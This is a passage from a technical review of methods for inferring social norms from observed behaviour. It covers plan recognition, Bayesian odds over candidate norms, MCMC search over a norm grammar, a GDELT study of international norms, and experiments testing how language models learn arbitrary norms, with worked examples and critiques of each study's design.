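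Cranefield and colleagues judge the extension "too memory intensive to be practical in any reasonably sized domain". Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that the sets may be very large and suggest compressing them, for example by storing only the elements missing from a set. An observer could similarly store only nonzero counts, which would help if agents used a small part of a large environment.

Listing the alternatives also takes computing time. A journey with ten successive choices between two roads has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible routes, and the observer has to compare the one it saw with all the others. Ten more choices raise the number to over a million.

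### A trial on a road network

Oren and Meneguzzi's evidence for the method is an unpublished trial, which they describe briefly and without figures. Agents drove around a simulated road network under norms such as keeping to the correct side of the road, avoiding or passing through certain areas, and not turning left. When every driver complied fully, a newcomer watching them identified the forbidden and required states and tasks. After only a few journeys, it also listed many false obligations.

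The trial offers only modest support because it used an earlier version of the algorithm, which considered whole journeys and didn't attach norms to particular tasks. The reported success also depended on full compliance, so it doesn't show whether counting works when norms are violated.

### When the observer has the wrong map

The method relies on mostly compliant agents, a recognisable goal and a known plan library. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that the plan recogniser returns exactly one plan for each trace, and they note that the quality of the identified norms depends heavily on the recogniser's accuracy. If a reader goes upstairs to the café but the observer thinks she is heading for the reading room, the observer will compare her route with the wrong alternatives.

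Mistakes in the plan library have different effects depending on whether it has too few routes or too many. If the observer doesn't know that the archive leads to the reading room, it has no reason to suspect a prohibition when readers avoid the archive. This causes no trouble until someone shows the observer the short cut, which it will then consider acceptable. An omitted route can therefore reduce behavioural precision, measured over the conduct the observer's norms allow. An omission could also make the proposed filter for unavoidable obligations discard a real duty. If the observer doesn't know that readers can get past the registration desk without stopping, it will think they have no choice and discard the duty to register.

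Suppose the plan library includes a side door to the reading room that opens only with a staff card. Readers never use the door because they can't open it, so the observer wrongly lists it as forbidden. Watching more readers won't correct the mistake, since none of them will use it either. If the newcomer is a delivery robot with a staff card, it will take a longer route even though it is allowed to use the door, so its behavioural recall will be lower. To avoid this error, the observer has to know which of the building's routes were open to the agents it watched.

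## How can compliance and violation both count as evidence?

Mining rebukes works only where people break norms, while comparing routes works best where people follow them. In most groups, people do some of both. In 2016 Cranefield and colleagues, including the inventors of both approaches, published a method that learns from compliance and violation together.

The observer starts with a list of candidate norms. After each trace, it calculates how probable the trace would be if each candidate were in force, and how probable it would be if there were no norms. A candidate gains credibility if the trace is more probable under it than under no norms, and loses credibility if the trace is less probable.

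### Six forms of norm

The method treats behaviour as movement through a network of places, and its norm language has six forms:

| Form | Meaning | Example in a library |
|---|---|---|
| eventually(y) | Every trip must include y | Visit the registration desk at some point |
| never(y) | No trip may include y | Keep out of the archive |
| next(x, y) | After x, go straight to y | From the entrance, go straight to the registration desk |
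| not next(x, y) | After x, don't go straight to y | Don't go straight from the café to the reading room |
| eventually(x, y) | After x, visit y before the trip ends | After the shelves, visit the loans desk |
| never(x, y) | After x, stay away from y | After the café, stay out of the rare books room |

The language has no permissions and no way to write "unless". A condition can refer only to a place the traveller has already visited, so a norm can depend on a visit to the café but not on a fire alarm.

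Each candidate is the hypothesis that a particular norm is the only one in force. The observer compares it with the null hypothesis, H∅, that there are no norms.

### Why the method uses odds

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after data D as

p(H | D) = p(H) × p(D | H) ÷ p(D).

The difficult part is p(D), the overall probability of the data. If exactly one candidate norm could hold, we could calculate p(D) by adding up each candidate's contribution. But norms don't exclude one another. A library can forbid food and also require registration, and two differently worded norms can allow exactly the same trips. The candidates' probabilities therefore needn't add up to 1.

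Cranefield and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each candidate n only with the null hypothesis:

O(n | D) = O(n) × p(D | n) ÷ p(D | H∅)

Here O(n) is the odds of the norm against no norm before the observation, and O(n | D) is the odds afterwards. p(D) cancels out because it appears on both sides of the comparison. Odds of 3 mean that the norm is three times as probable as no norm. They don't give its overall probability, because a combination of several norms might explain the data far better than either hypothesis.

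The observer updates the odds twice for each trace, once for the sanctions it saw and once for the route.

### How probable are the sanctions?

The calculation for sanctions uses three probabilities:

- p_obs is the probability that somebody notices a violation.
- p_sanc is the probability that a person who notices it responds with a sanction.
- p_pun is the probability that a traveller receives a stray punishment at any given step, for reasons unrelated to a norm.

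For each step of the trip, the observer checks whether the step would violate n and whether a sanction followed, then looks up the probability:

| | Sanction | No sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Step violates n | p_pun + (1 − p_pun) × p_obs × p_sanc | (1 − p_pun) × (1 − p_obs × p_sanc) |
| Step doesn't violate n | p_pun | 1 − p_pun |

Multiplying these values over all the steps gives the likelihood of the sanctions. Under the null hypothesis no step is a violation, so every value comes from the bottom row. Steps that comply with n have the same probability under both hypotheses, so they leave the odds unchanged whether or not a sanction follows. For example, a librarian's rebuke for eating doesn't count against a candidate norm about talking.

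### How probable is the route?

To calculate the probability of a route, the observer needs a model of how people choose one. Cranefield and colleagues assume that an agent lists all the plans that would achieve its goal, then decides whether to comply. If it decides to comply, it picks at random from the plans that don't violate the norm. Otherwise it picks at random from all of them, so it may still happen to follow the norm. This gives

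p(o | n, g, P) = p_comp × W(compliant plans containing o) ÷ W(compliant plans) + (1 − p_comp) × W(plans containing o) ÷ W(all plans).

The symbols have these meanings:

- o is the observed path, which may be only part of a longer trip.
- g is the goal, consisting of a starting point and a destination.
- P is the plan library, and "all plans" means all the plans in P that achieve g.
- p_comp is the compliance rate.
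- W is the total weight of a set of plans. A plan that agents prefer can have a larger weight, but the experiments gave all plans equal weight.

If no plan complies with n, the first term becomes zero, because the method assumes a compliant agent would have given up its goal. If the observer knows of no plan for the goal, it skips this part of the update.

### A worked example

In one example network, a traveller can get from a to d only through b or through c. The candidate norm is "do not go to b after a". The two plans are equally likely without a norm, and the compliance rate is 0.99.

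A trip through c has a probability of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × ½ = 0.995 if the norm is in force and ½ if there is no norm, so it multiplies the odds that the norm is in force by 0.995 ÷ 0.5 = 1.99. A trip through b has a probability of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × ½ = 0.005 under the norm and ½ without it, so it multiplies those odds by 0.005 ÷ 0.5 = 0.01.

For sanctions, the experiments set p_obs and p_sanc to 0.99 and p_pun to 0.01. If the norm is in force, a sanction at b has a probability of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. If there is no norm, the sanction must be a stray punishment, with a probability of 0.01. A sanction at b therefore multiplies the odds by about 98, and the absence of one multiplies them by about 0.02. Together, the two updates give:

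| Observation | Factor for the route | Factor for sanctions | Combined factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through c, no sanction | 1.99 | 1 | 1.99 |
| Through b, sanction at b | 0.01 | 98 | 0.98 |
| Through b, no sanction | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

A punished violation leaves the odds almost unchanged. Either a generally obedient traveller broke a norm or somebody punished an innocent one, and with these settings each happens about one time in a hundred. In a society with a compliance rate of 0.7, violations are more common, so the same punished trip would multiply the odds by about 29.

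An unpunished trip through b is much more damaging. The experiments started each candidate at odds of 0.5. Ten trips through c would raise the odds to about 487, and one unpunished trip through b would then reduce them to about 0.1. This makes the method vulnerable to legitimate exceptions. If the road through c is closed one morning and travellers are allowed to use b, nobody will punish them, and the observer will treat each trip through b as strong evidence that the norm doesn't exist.

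The size of the penalty depends on the assumption that nearly every violation leads to a visible sanction. According to *Reading the Room* (2026), people typically enforce norms through silence, avoidance, withdrawal of cooperation and other signals that carry little information. If only one noticed violation in ten led to a recognisable rebuke, seeing no rebuke would multiply the odds by about 0.9 instead of 0.02. A rebuke would still raise them, by a factor of about 11.

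### What the likelihoods correct

The calculation avoids several errors that Oren and Meneguzzi's counts can produce. Neither a duty to cross the library's lobby nor a prohibition on crossing the roof excludes any route to the reading room, so the odds of either norm never change.

The method also adjusts for the number of routes. Suppose readers choose freely among ten routes, and the observer sees one trip by each. For any route, each of the nine other trips multiplies the odds of a prohibition by 1.11, and the single trip along it multiplies them by 0.01. The odds fall to less than 3% of their starting value, even before the observer considers the absence of sanctions. Simple counting would instead favour all ten prohibitions, because nine trips comply with each and only one violates it.

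These benefits depend on observers knowing the plan library and the traveller's goal, which Oren and Meneguzzi's method also requires. They also need values for the compliance and sanction rates, and wrong values can distort the results.

### Testing the method on simulated trips

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a random network of 35 places with seven true norms. The learner watched a simulated agent that knew the norms make trips through the network. It then ranked the candidate norms by their odds and adopted a set number from the top, even if some were less likely than the null hypothesis. The researchers call this approach conservative because the learner may avoid conduct that is allowed.

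The learner was scored on behavioural precision (the share of the conduct it allowed that was permissible) and recall (the share of permissible conduct that it allowed). A false norm that makes no difference to the test trips doesn't affect these scores, although it could matter on other trips.

The main comparison gave three methods the same kind of data, including sanctions. One was the Bayesian method, another was the sanction mining of Savarimuthu and colleagues, and the third was Oren and Meneguzzi's plan recognition method. After 20 observations, the average results were:

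| Violation rate | Bayesian: precision / recall | Sanction mining: precision / recall | Plan recognition: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 0.3 | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 0.6 | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 1 | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

At a violation rate of 1, agents ignored the norms and chose at random from all their plans. Their routes contained no information about the norms, so any evidence had to come from sanctions.

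The Bayesian method did far better than its rivals, but its precision was only 65%, so a newcomer relying on what it had learned would still break a true norm on about one trip in three. Longer observation hardly improved precision. At the lowest violation rate, precision was 63% after one observation and 65% after 20, while recall rose from 43% to 96%. The additional trips mostly taught the learner to stop avoiding permissible routes. The paper gives no score for an agent that ignores norms altogether, so it's unclear how much of the 65% came from learning.

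Results looked better in a short 2015 paper by Cranefield and colleagues, which reported norm-compliant behaviour at least 70% of the time with many norms, and up to 99% of the time with few, when violations were rare. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.95, while the 2016 figures for the lowest violation rate give about 0.77. The 2015 learner adopted the ten highest-ranked norms and the 2016 learner adopted about 18, which may explain some of the difference. Cranefield cites the 70% to 99% range in a later talk, *A Bayesian approach to learning norms from observation in multi-agent systems*, but it shouldn't be taken as the result of the 2016 comparison.

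### Was the comparison fair?

The simulated agents chose their routes using the same decision model that the Bayesian learner used to calculate likelihoods. The test therefore shows that the method can recover information from data that fit its assumptions. It doesn't show whether people choose routes this way, or how well the method would work if they didn't.

Cranefield and colleagues also wrote the true norms in the language the Bayesian method uses. Oren and Meneguzzi's method attaches norms to tasks and can't directly express "after x, never visit y". Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge this possible mismatch, but argue that the comparison is still valid because they scored conduct, not the wording of the norms.

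Their reply is only partly convincing. Scoring conduct is fair to a method that can express an equivalent norm in other words, but it doesn't help one whose language has no equivalent. If travellers must not go directly from a to b but may reach b from elsewhere, a learner that can only forbid b altogether will lose recall however well it uses the evidence. This is a real weakness for users who need conditional norms, but it makes the comparison a poor test of whether combining two kinds of evidence helps.

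The results are harder to interpret because the methods selected norms differently. The Bayesian learner adopted about 18 norms when only seven were true, so at least 11 were false or redundant. Some of these may have been candidates that the trips neither supported nor contradicted, since such candidates keep their starting odds and can outrank those whose odds have fallen. Cranefield and colleagues say that the rival methods did badly because they inferred many more norms and restricted the agent too much. The plan recognition method adopted more, averaging between 25 and 27. But sanction mining adopted fewer than the Bayesian learner at every violation rate, averaging between 8 and 17, so the number of norms can't explain its failure.

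The choice of norms probably mattered more. At the lowest violation rate, the spread of the sanction-mining scores is possible only if precision was either 0% or 100% in every run. In 45% of runs, the learner allowed a few permissible trips and no forbidden ones, and in the rest it allowed no permissible trips. One false prohibition on a busy junction could block a large share of trips. In the original mining algorithms, the agent asked a neighbour to confirm each candidate norm, which would have removed many such errors. Cranefield and colleagues don't mention a confirmation step in their comparison.

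The paper reports 50 runs, but an average of 17.95 norms can't come from 50 whole numbers, though it could come from 20. If there were only 20 runs, the individual scores would be less certain, but the differences are so large that the ranking would hardly be affected.

Comparing the Bayesian method with and without sanctions tests the central idea better, because the norm language and decision model stay the same. With 1% violations, precision began at about 60% with sanctions and 55% without. With 30% violations, sanctions made a bigger difference, raising precision and lowering recall. Stray punishments may have led the learner to reject some permissible trips. However, the researchers conclude that sanctions substantially improve recall, which contradicts this result.

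Precision and recall rose slightly as the number of true norms increased from one to seven, but the error bars overlapped too much to establish an effect.

### Looking for norms between countries

Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield applied the approach to real human data in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*. GDELT is a public database in which software records events reported in the news. They took events between governments from June 2018 to June 2019 and classified each under one of 20 headings, such as "consult", "threaten" or "provide aid".

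The researchers then grouped related events by linking any two that the same news source mentioned and joining the links into chains. Some of the first chains contained as many as 20,000 events, partly because famous events connected unrelated stories. After making separate copies of heavily mentioned events and removing some faulty BBC identifiers, the researchers had 513,906 sequences, each involving one pair of countries. The longest had 161 events.

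No plan library exists for international politics, so Murali and colleagues instead used a sequence memoizer, a statistical model that predicts the next event from all the events before it. Its predictions served as the null hypothesis. The 1,640 candidate norms were obligations and prohibitions on each type of event, either unconditional or triggered by an earlier event. For example, if one country consults another, the second might have a duty to consult in return. The researchers treated disapproving, rejecting and reducing relations as sanctions, but left out threats and attacks because these are likely to be subject to norms themselves.

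They estimated a separate compliance rate for each candidate from the data:

compliance rate = (times triggered − violations + 1) ÷ (times triggered + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 prevent a rate of exactly zero or one. They estimated the rate of sanctions in a similar way.

Of the 1,640 candidates, 173 were more likely than the null hypothesis. These comprised 154 conditional obligations, 16 conditional prohibitions and 3 unconditional obligations. Four of the six highest-ranked were:

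| Candidate obligation | Compliance rate | Share of violations sanctioned |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the other country | 22.5% | 1.1% |
| Consult in return after being consulted | 49.7% | 1.9% |
| Express an intention to cooperate | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| After consulting, express an intention to cooperate | 2.0% | 0.9% |

To test the result, Murali and colleagues compared the sequence model on its own with a version that included the top-ranked norm, an obligation to consult. Adding the norm improved the fit to the data by 75,355 units of log likelihood. They also used the plain sequence model to generate 58 artificial datasets of the same size. Adding the norm made the fit worse in all 58, so the improvement on the real data is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.02).

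A better fit is weak evidence of a norm, though. The total improvement is very large because there are so many sequences, but it averages only about 0.15 units per sequence. The researchers chose the norm, estimated its compliance and sanction rates, and measured the fit on the same data. Selecting the best of 1,640 candidates can't explain an improvement this large, but some other pattern that the sequence model misses might explain it. For instance, a model that only distinguished diplomatic talks from other dealings might also have improved the fit.

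The compliance rates are a further reason for doubt, because a rule that countries ignore 98% of the time is hard to describe as a shared standard. Even the stronger result about consulting in return may partly reflect how news is recorded, since a single meeting could appear as each country consulting the other.

Murali and colleagues recognise that normal behaviour need not be normative. They argue that finding sanctions for every inferred norm is some reason to think these norms are real. But only about 1% of failures to consult led to what they counted as a sanction, and the disapproval may have concerned something else. Their obligations have no deadlines, so the method treats a sequence without a consultation as a violation from the start. It then counts any suitable act of disapproval later in the sequence as punishment for not consulting. A useful check would be whether countries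 disapprove less often in sequences where the consultation takes place.

The researchers list other limitations. They considered only one norm at a time, looked for norms that apply to all countries, used a single year of data, and relied on GDELT to recognise when two reports describe the same event. They regard the study as a first step and say social scientists need to validate the findings. The published version of *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (2021) refers readers to a dataset of the event sequences, which others can use to test different explanations.

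### Do newer learners use compliance?

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) applies related reasoning to simulated groups. Each agent assumes that most others follow a shared set of norms while pursuing their own desires, so a newcomer can infer the norms from both compliance and violation. Agents that begin with different beliefs about the norms can come to agree, which keeps the norms stable and makes them easier for newcomers to learn.

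Large language models don't necessarily reason in this way. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated cafés, shops and other settings, each with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm. A model had 200 steps to learn the norm while doing its own tasks, and a red cross immediately marked anyone who broke it. *NormGym* then tested the models in new situations. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, or 90.7% when told the norm, so most of its difficulty was working out what the norm was.

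The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It revised this belief only when it received a penalty itself, after other agents had made 173 unpenalised moves that would have broken the supposed rule. Every real violation in NormGym is penalised, so a learner that knew this could have rejected the rule after one such move.

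Li and colleagues also recruited 50 people to act as newcomers, who mostly reported learning by watching others or by combining what they saw with their own experience. Training a small model on related tasks raised its success rate on unfamiliar norms from 0% to at most 13.7%, but the model still barely revised its beliefs after observing other agents.

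## Must the possible norms be listed in advance?

The Bayesian method of Cranefield and colleagues (2016) can choose only among norms listed in advance. The list for the travel test contained 1,932 norms, according to *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021). Cranefield and Dhiman replaced the list with a small set of rules that can generate infinitely many norms, and a search that examines only some of them.

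### How the list grows

A norm about one place, such as "keep out of y", has as many versions as there are places. A norm about two places, such as "after x, never visit y", has a version for every pair, so the number of versions grows as the square of the number of places. The 35 places in the travel test give 1,225 pairs, and 350 places would give 122,500. A norm about three places, such as "after w and then x, never visit y", would have 42,875 versions on the 35-place map.

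In the 2016 norm language, a norm could involve at most two places. Two of the language's forms applied to any pair of places, and those forms alone should give 2,450 candidate norms on that map, so the researchers' program presumably skipped some pairs, such as places that no trip could connect.

A computer can easily score 1,932 norms one by one, but scoring combinations of them is much harder. The simulated society had seven norms, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose seven from 1,932. A computer that scored a billion sets a second would need more than 600 years to score just the sets of seven. This explains why Cranefield and colleagues scored one norm at a time and left sets of norms for future work. They suggested that an observer could first find the norms with the best individual odds, then decide which sets to consider.

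That shortcut doesn't work for exceptions. A permission to talk during a fire alarm restricts nothing on its own, so its odds never change. It improves the explanation only when combined with the rule of silence, so an observer has to score the two together.

### Rules for generating norms

Cranefield and Dhiman's main example is a simulated robot arm that clears blocks from part of a table. The blocks are red, blue or green, and square, circular or triangular. The table has three zones. The robot moves the blocks in any order and may put each one in any zone, unless a norm restricts it. An observer watches several runs of the task and tries to work out the norm.

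A probabilistic context-free grammar generates the possible norms. It is a set of rules for building expressions, and each rule has a probability. The grammar builds an obligation from a zone and a condition. The condition describes either the block to be moved next or an earlier move followed by a further condition. Since a condition can contain another condition, norms have no maximum length.

Each block description has four options for colour and four for shape, including "any", and each earlier move also has one of three zones. A permission has four options each for colour, shape and zone. This gives the following numbers of possible norms:

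| Earlier moves in the condition | Obligations | Obligations with one permission |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 3,072 |
| 1 | 2,304 | 147,456 |
| 2 | 110,592 | about 7 million |
| 3 | about 5 million | about 340 million |

The permission is how the grammar expresses an exception. In the test, the true norm combined an obligation with a permission:

- After putting a red block in zone 1, put the next block in zone 2.
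- Square blocks may go in zone 3.

After a red block has gone into zone 1, a circular or triangular block must therefore go in zone 2, while a square block may go in zone 2 or zone 3. The permission overrides only part of the obligation, because a square block still must not go in zone 1. At all other times the robot may use any zone, so the permission makes no difference.

### One step of the search

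The observer explores these norms with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method for sampling from a probability distribution that is too large to calculate in full. Cranefield and Dhiman adapted a version that Saad and colleagues published in 2019 for generating computer programs. The algorithm keeps one norm at a time, and at each step it proposes a change to that norm, which it then accepts or rejects.

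Suppose the current norm has the right obligation but the wrong exception, allowing triangular blocks in zone 3 instead of square ones. One step might go like this:

1. The algorithm picks one part of the expression at random, with an equal chance for every part. Here it picks the shape in the permission.
2. It uses the grammar to generate a replacement for that part, and gets "square".
3. It calculates how probable the observed runs are under the old norm and under the new one.
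4. It uses the ratio of these probabilities to decide whether to accept the change.

In step 3, the observer uses the 2016 method's model of behaviour and assumes that the robot ignores the norms in 10% of runs. Suppose the observer has seen one run, in which the robot put a red block in zone 1 and then a square block in zone 3, and neither norm restricted any other move. A robot ignoring the norms would put the square block in zone 3 with probability ⅓. Under the old norm, a compliant robot would never do so, so the overall probability of the move is 0.1 × ⅓ = 0.033. Under the new norm, a compliant robot would do so half the time, so the probability is 0.1 × ⅓ + 0.9 × ½ = 0.483. The other moves are equally probable under both norms, so they cancel out when the norms are compared.

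The basic acceptance ratio is

r = [p(runs | new norm) ÷ p(runs | old norm)] × [size of old norm ÷ size of new norm],

where size means the number of parts in the expression. Both norms here are the same size, so r is 0.483 ÷ 0.033, or 14.5. If r is at least 1, the algorithm accepts the change. Otherwise it accepts with probability r, which lets the search leave a norm that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

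The norms' prior probabilities don't appear in the ratio because the proposal already accounts for them. The algorithm draws replacements from the grammar, so it seldom proposes improbable ones. The sizes correct for the smaller chance of picking each part of a longer expression.

Cranefield and Dhiman added a weighting for relevance. Many norms that the grammar can generate do not apply to the task, such as a rule for green triangles when there are none to move. Under the weighting, a norm is relevant only if it makes the observed runs more probable than they would be with no norm, and the prior of an irrelevant norm is multiplied by 0.1. In the example, the square block's move has a probability of 0.333 with no norm. The old norm gives the move a lower probability and the new norm gives it a higher one, so only the old norm's prior is reduced, which raises r from 14.5 to 145. If the algorithm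 later proposed going back to the old norm, it would accept with a probability of 1 in 145.

After thousands of steps, the algorithm should have visited each norm in proportion to its posterior probability. The observer can then adopt the norm visited most often, or calculate the posterior score of every visited norm and adopt the one that scores highest.

### What an exception costs

The observer finds the prior probability of a norm by multiplying the probabilities of all the rules and values needed to build it. Cranefield and Dhiman gave "no norm" a prior of 0.5. They made short conditions more probable than long ones, and "any colour" more probable than a particular colour.

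A prior that favours shorter norms keeps out useless exceptions. Suppose an obligation applies only to blue triangles, and a longer version adds that green triangles may go in zone 1. The two versions allow exactly the same moves, so no observation can favour either. The shorter one remains more probable because it has the higher prior.

A real exception has to overcome the same disadvantage. In an invented example, a grammar adds a permission to one obligation in five, and picks "any colour" with probability 0.4, "square" with 0.2 and "zone 3" with 0.25. The obligation with the exception for squares then starts out 200 times less probable than the obligation alone.

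If robots ignore the norm in 10% of runs, each run in which a square block goes to zone 3 after a red block in zone 1 multiplies the odds of the exception by 14.5. If the square block goes to zone 2 instead, the odds roughly halve, because a robot with two permitted zones would choose zone 2 only half the time. Six runs split equally between the two zones are enough to overcome the 200-fold disadvantage. If robots ignored the norm in half of all runs, it would take 24. An exception that applies only once a year, such as during a fire alarm, could therefore take years to learn even from perfect records.

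The search also makes exceptions harder to find. In the expressions that Cranefield and Dhiman print, a permission sits beside the obligation, so changing part of the obligation can't add a permission. If the search has found the right obligation but no permission, it must redraw the whole expression to add an exception, and will probably lose the obligation. Finding the exception is easier if the current norm already has a permission, even a useless one, that later steps can modify.

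### The travel test and the robot test

Cranefield and Dhiman first repeated the travel test from 2016. When the agent ignored the norms 1% of the time, the search had 68% behavioural precision and 90% recall, compared with 65% and 96% for the method that used the full list. When the agent ignored them 30% of the time, the search was around 7% worse on precision and 5% worse on recall. Precision varied between runs, with standard deviations of 12 and 15 points, so the small gain at 1% is weak evidence that the search was better. The search also had little room to improve on the other method, because the full list already included all the true norms.

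In the robot test, the share of runs in which the robot ignored the norm ranged from 0 to 0.55 in steps of 0.05, with three trials at each level. Each trial used ten separate searches of 4,800 steps. Up to a share of 0.25, the norm with the highest posterior score was the true one or one equivalent to it for this task. At higher shares, "no norm" sometimes scored higher than the true norm. The boundary is approximate, since the paper also says failures start at 0.25. Under the chosen prior, "no norm" was the better explanation of the runs in those failed cases, so the failures weren't search errors.

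The paper also measures how well an agent would behave if it adopted the most frequent norm. Some of the results were:

| Share of runs ignoring the norm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 97.4% |
| 0.10 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 83.9% | 93.9% |
| 0.35 | 77.3% | 87.8% |
| 0.55 | 81.6% | 93.8% |

The scores probably vary because each is based on only three trials. They are much higher than in the travel test, but this norm is easy to obey by accident, since it matters only after a red block has gone into zone 1. A robot that chose zones at random would comply in at least 82% of runs if one of the five blocks were red, and in at least 64% if two were. The paper gives no score for a robot that ignores the norm, so the precision figures for the noisier trials may reflect little learning.

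The test doesn't show much need for a language with infinitely many possible norms either. The true norm mentions one earlier move and has one permission, and there are 147,456 norms of that form. A computer could have scored them all, although the ten searches took only 48,000 steps in total. Searching would save more steps with longer norms, but the test didn't include any.

### When the searches disagree

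The ten searches in each trial started from very different norms, but if they had run for long enough, all ten should have visited any given norm about equally often. Statisticians check this with R̂, which compares the variation between searches with the variation within them and should fall towards 1 as the searches get longer. Since R̂ was designed for numbers, Cranefield and Dhiman defined a distance between two norms based on how many parts their expressions share. On average, R̂ rose from 1.05 to 1.24 as they increased the length of search examined from 50 steps to 1,200.

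The searches had therefore not converged, so an observer can't treat the share of steps spent on a norm as its probability. It can't claim, for example, to be 80% sure that square blocks are exempt, or use such figures to weight its predictions of what the robot will do next.

The ranking by posterior score is less affected, because the observer can calculate a norm's prior and likelihood directly, regardless of how often the search visited it. But the ranking includes only norms that the search found. In some of the noisier trials, the search found neither the true norm nor an equivalent. The researchers could see this because they knew the true norm, but a newcomer would have no way to tell. The precision and recall figures depend on the most frequent norm, so longer searches might have produced different figures.

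### What someone still has to supply

Even without a list, the observer needs a norm language that can express the true norm. If the robot's rule depended on the weight of a block, a grammar of colours and shapes couldn't express it. The published grammar also allows only one permission, and that permission can't depend on earlier moves. The grammar can't express an exception to an exception either, as when a fire alarm would suspend a rule but the alarm is only a test.

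The observer also needs a formula for the likelihood of behaviour in its particular setting. With blocks, the formula works out which zones are permitted for each move and assumes that the agent chooses among them at random. A formula for library readers would have to account for why they come and which rooms they like. Cranefield and Dhiman also assume that the observer knows, or has accurately estimated, how often agents ignore the norms.

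The 2016 method can update its odds after every trace, whereas this search works on a fixed set of observations. Cranefield and Dhiman leave incremental learning and more efficient search to future work.

### Language models that propose norms

A language model can suggest possible rules in ordinary words or computer code, without a purpose-written grammar. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, the closest recent counterpart to Cranefield and Dhiman's method. ROTE prompts a language model to write short Python programs that could have produced an agent's observed actions. It then weighs the programs using Bayes' theorem, with a prior that favours short ones. Each program predicts one action at every step, and ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε among the others. ROTE can compute a likelihood by running a program,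 so nobody has to write a separate formula for each setting.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world and a simulator of household robots, where it was up to 50% more accurate than rival methods. The grid-world agents followed ten hand-written routines, such as patrolling, and such routines suit a method that looks for programs. But ROTE also predicted human players' actions about as well as other people did.

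ROTE models routines, which needn't be norms. Each program also predicts a single action, such as taking the stairs. A norm against entering the archive leaves a reader free to take the stairs or the lift, so the norm's likelihood has to be spread over both. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related method in which language models also estimate the likelihoods, but its hypotheses are about what people are thinking.

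In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, Yu and Thompson (2026) used a language model to turn people's agreements into programs. In their experiment, 58 pairs repeatedly chose from six parking spots that varied in colour and price. Partners chose at the same time. They paid a heavy penalty if they picked the same spot and got a discount if they picked different spots of the same colour. They could discuss a strategy before each half of the game. The model received each pair's messages and choices from the first half and wrote five programs that might capture the pair's strategy.

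The model's best-fitting programs scored 0.66 for agreement with the pairs' choices in the second half. Programs written by trained people for some of the pairs scored 0.56, and random choice scored 0.045. The model's score may be partly due to its having five attempts per pair. It also had the messages, in which partners often described their plan, so the result doesn't show how well it could infer a norm from behaviour alone. Programs can easily express exceptions, though. For example, nine pairs had a preferred colour and a backup rule for when there weren't enough spots of that colour, which can be written as "if" and "otherwise".

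Yu and Thompson also provide some evidence for favouring short norms. They taught three of the more complex strategies to 1,348 new participants and paired them up. The strategies tended to become simpler or disappear when partners had learned different ones and couldn't discuss them, but largely survived when partners could talk halfway through. A strong preference for simplicity may therefore suit norms that spread by observation better than norms that people discuss.

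In other recent experiments, language models propose a norm without anyone calculating how well it explains the behaviour. Li and colleagues found that by the end of the learning phase in NormGym, Claude Opus 5 had often listed four or more rules, although each community had only one norm. A second model classified 43% of Opus 5's rules as spurious and another 29% as restating the task instructions. In one case, Opus 5 correctly described the shape of a queue but added an exit route and several areas to avoid. A prior that penalised each extra rule would discourage such additions unless they explained the behaviour better.

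The experiments in *Reading the Room* had a similar result. A newcomer joined a group of language models that answered exam questions together under one of 48 made-up norms, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer broke the norm, the others refused to share their reasoning. In several versions, a language model inferred the norm from examples, and in one version it also compared accepted messages with rejected ones.

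The newcomer also tended to copy individual members' harmless habits. In one case, the norm required a certain symbol, but the newcomer inferred that a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish" were required too. The researchers then limited answers to 200 words and introduced habits that used up space, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomer kept the habits and followed the norm less. With Gemma 4 31B, which had inferred norms best, both norm-following and task performance fell by more than half.

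Scoring proposals against the record, as ROTE does, could remove many of these extra rules, but it can't add a norm that the model never proposed. A grammar gives every norm it can express some chance of being generated, but a language model may be much less likely to propose a norm that is unlike anything in its training data, and local customs can be as odd as saying "brimble".

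## How can a norm and its exceptions be learned together?

An observer who hears a shout in the reading room has to decide whether it was a violation or fell under an exception. This is hard when the exception is rare. Suppose readers depart from the rule of silence on 5% of occasions when there is no fire alarm and on 90% of occasions when there is one, and that alarms make up 2% of occasions. A hundred observations would then contain about seven departures, five of them violations and two during alarms.

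If readers shout both times an alarm sounds, the evidence favours an exception for alarms by (0.9 ÷ 0.05)² = 18², or 324 to 1. But if the observer initially thought a thousand contexts equally plausible as exceptions, including rainy days and Tuesdays, the odds against an alarm exception started at about 1,000 to 1 and are still about 3 to 1. Shouting at a third alarm would bring the evidence to 18³, or 5,832 to 1, and the odds to nearly 6 to 1 in favour of the exception.

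To see why 324 to 1 isn't enough, suppose the rule has no exceptions and each of the thousand contexts comes up twice. One context in 400 would have violations both times by chance, so the observer would find two or three false exceptions with as much support as the alarm.

There is a 40% chance that fewer than two of a hundred observations fall during an alarm. Each reader who keeps quiet during an alarm divides the odds of the exception by 9.5.

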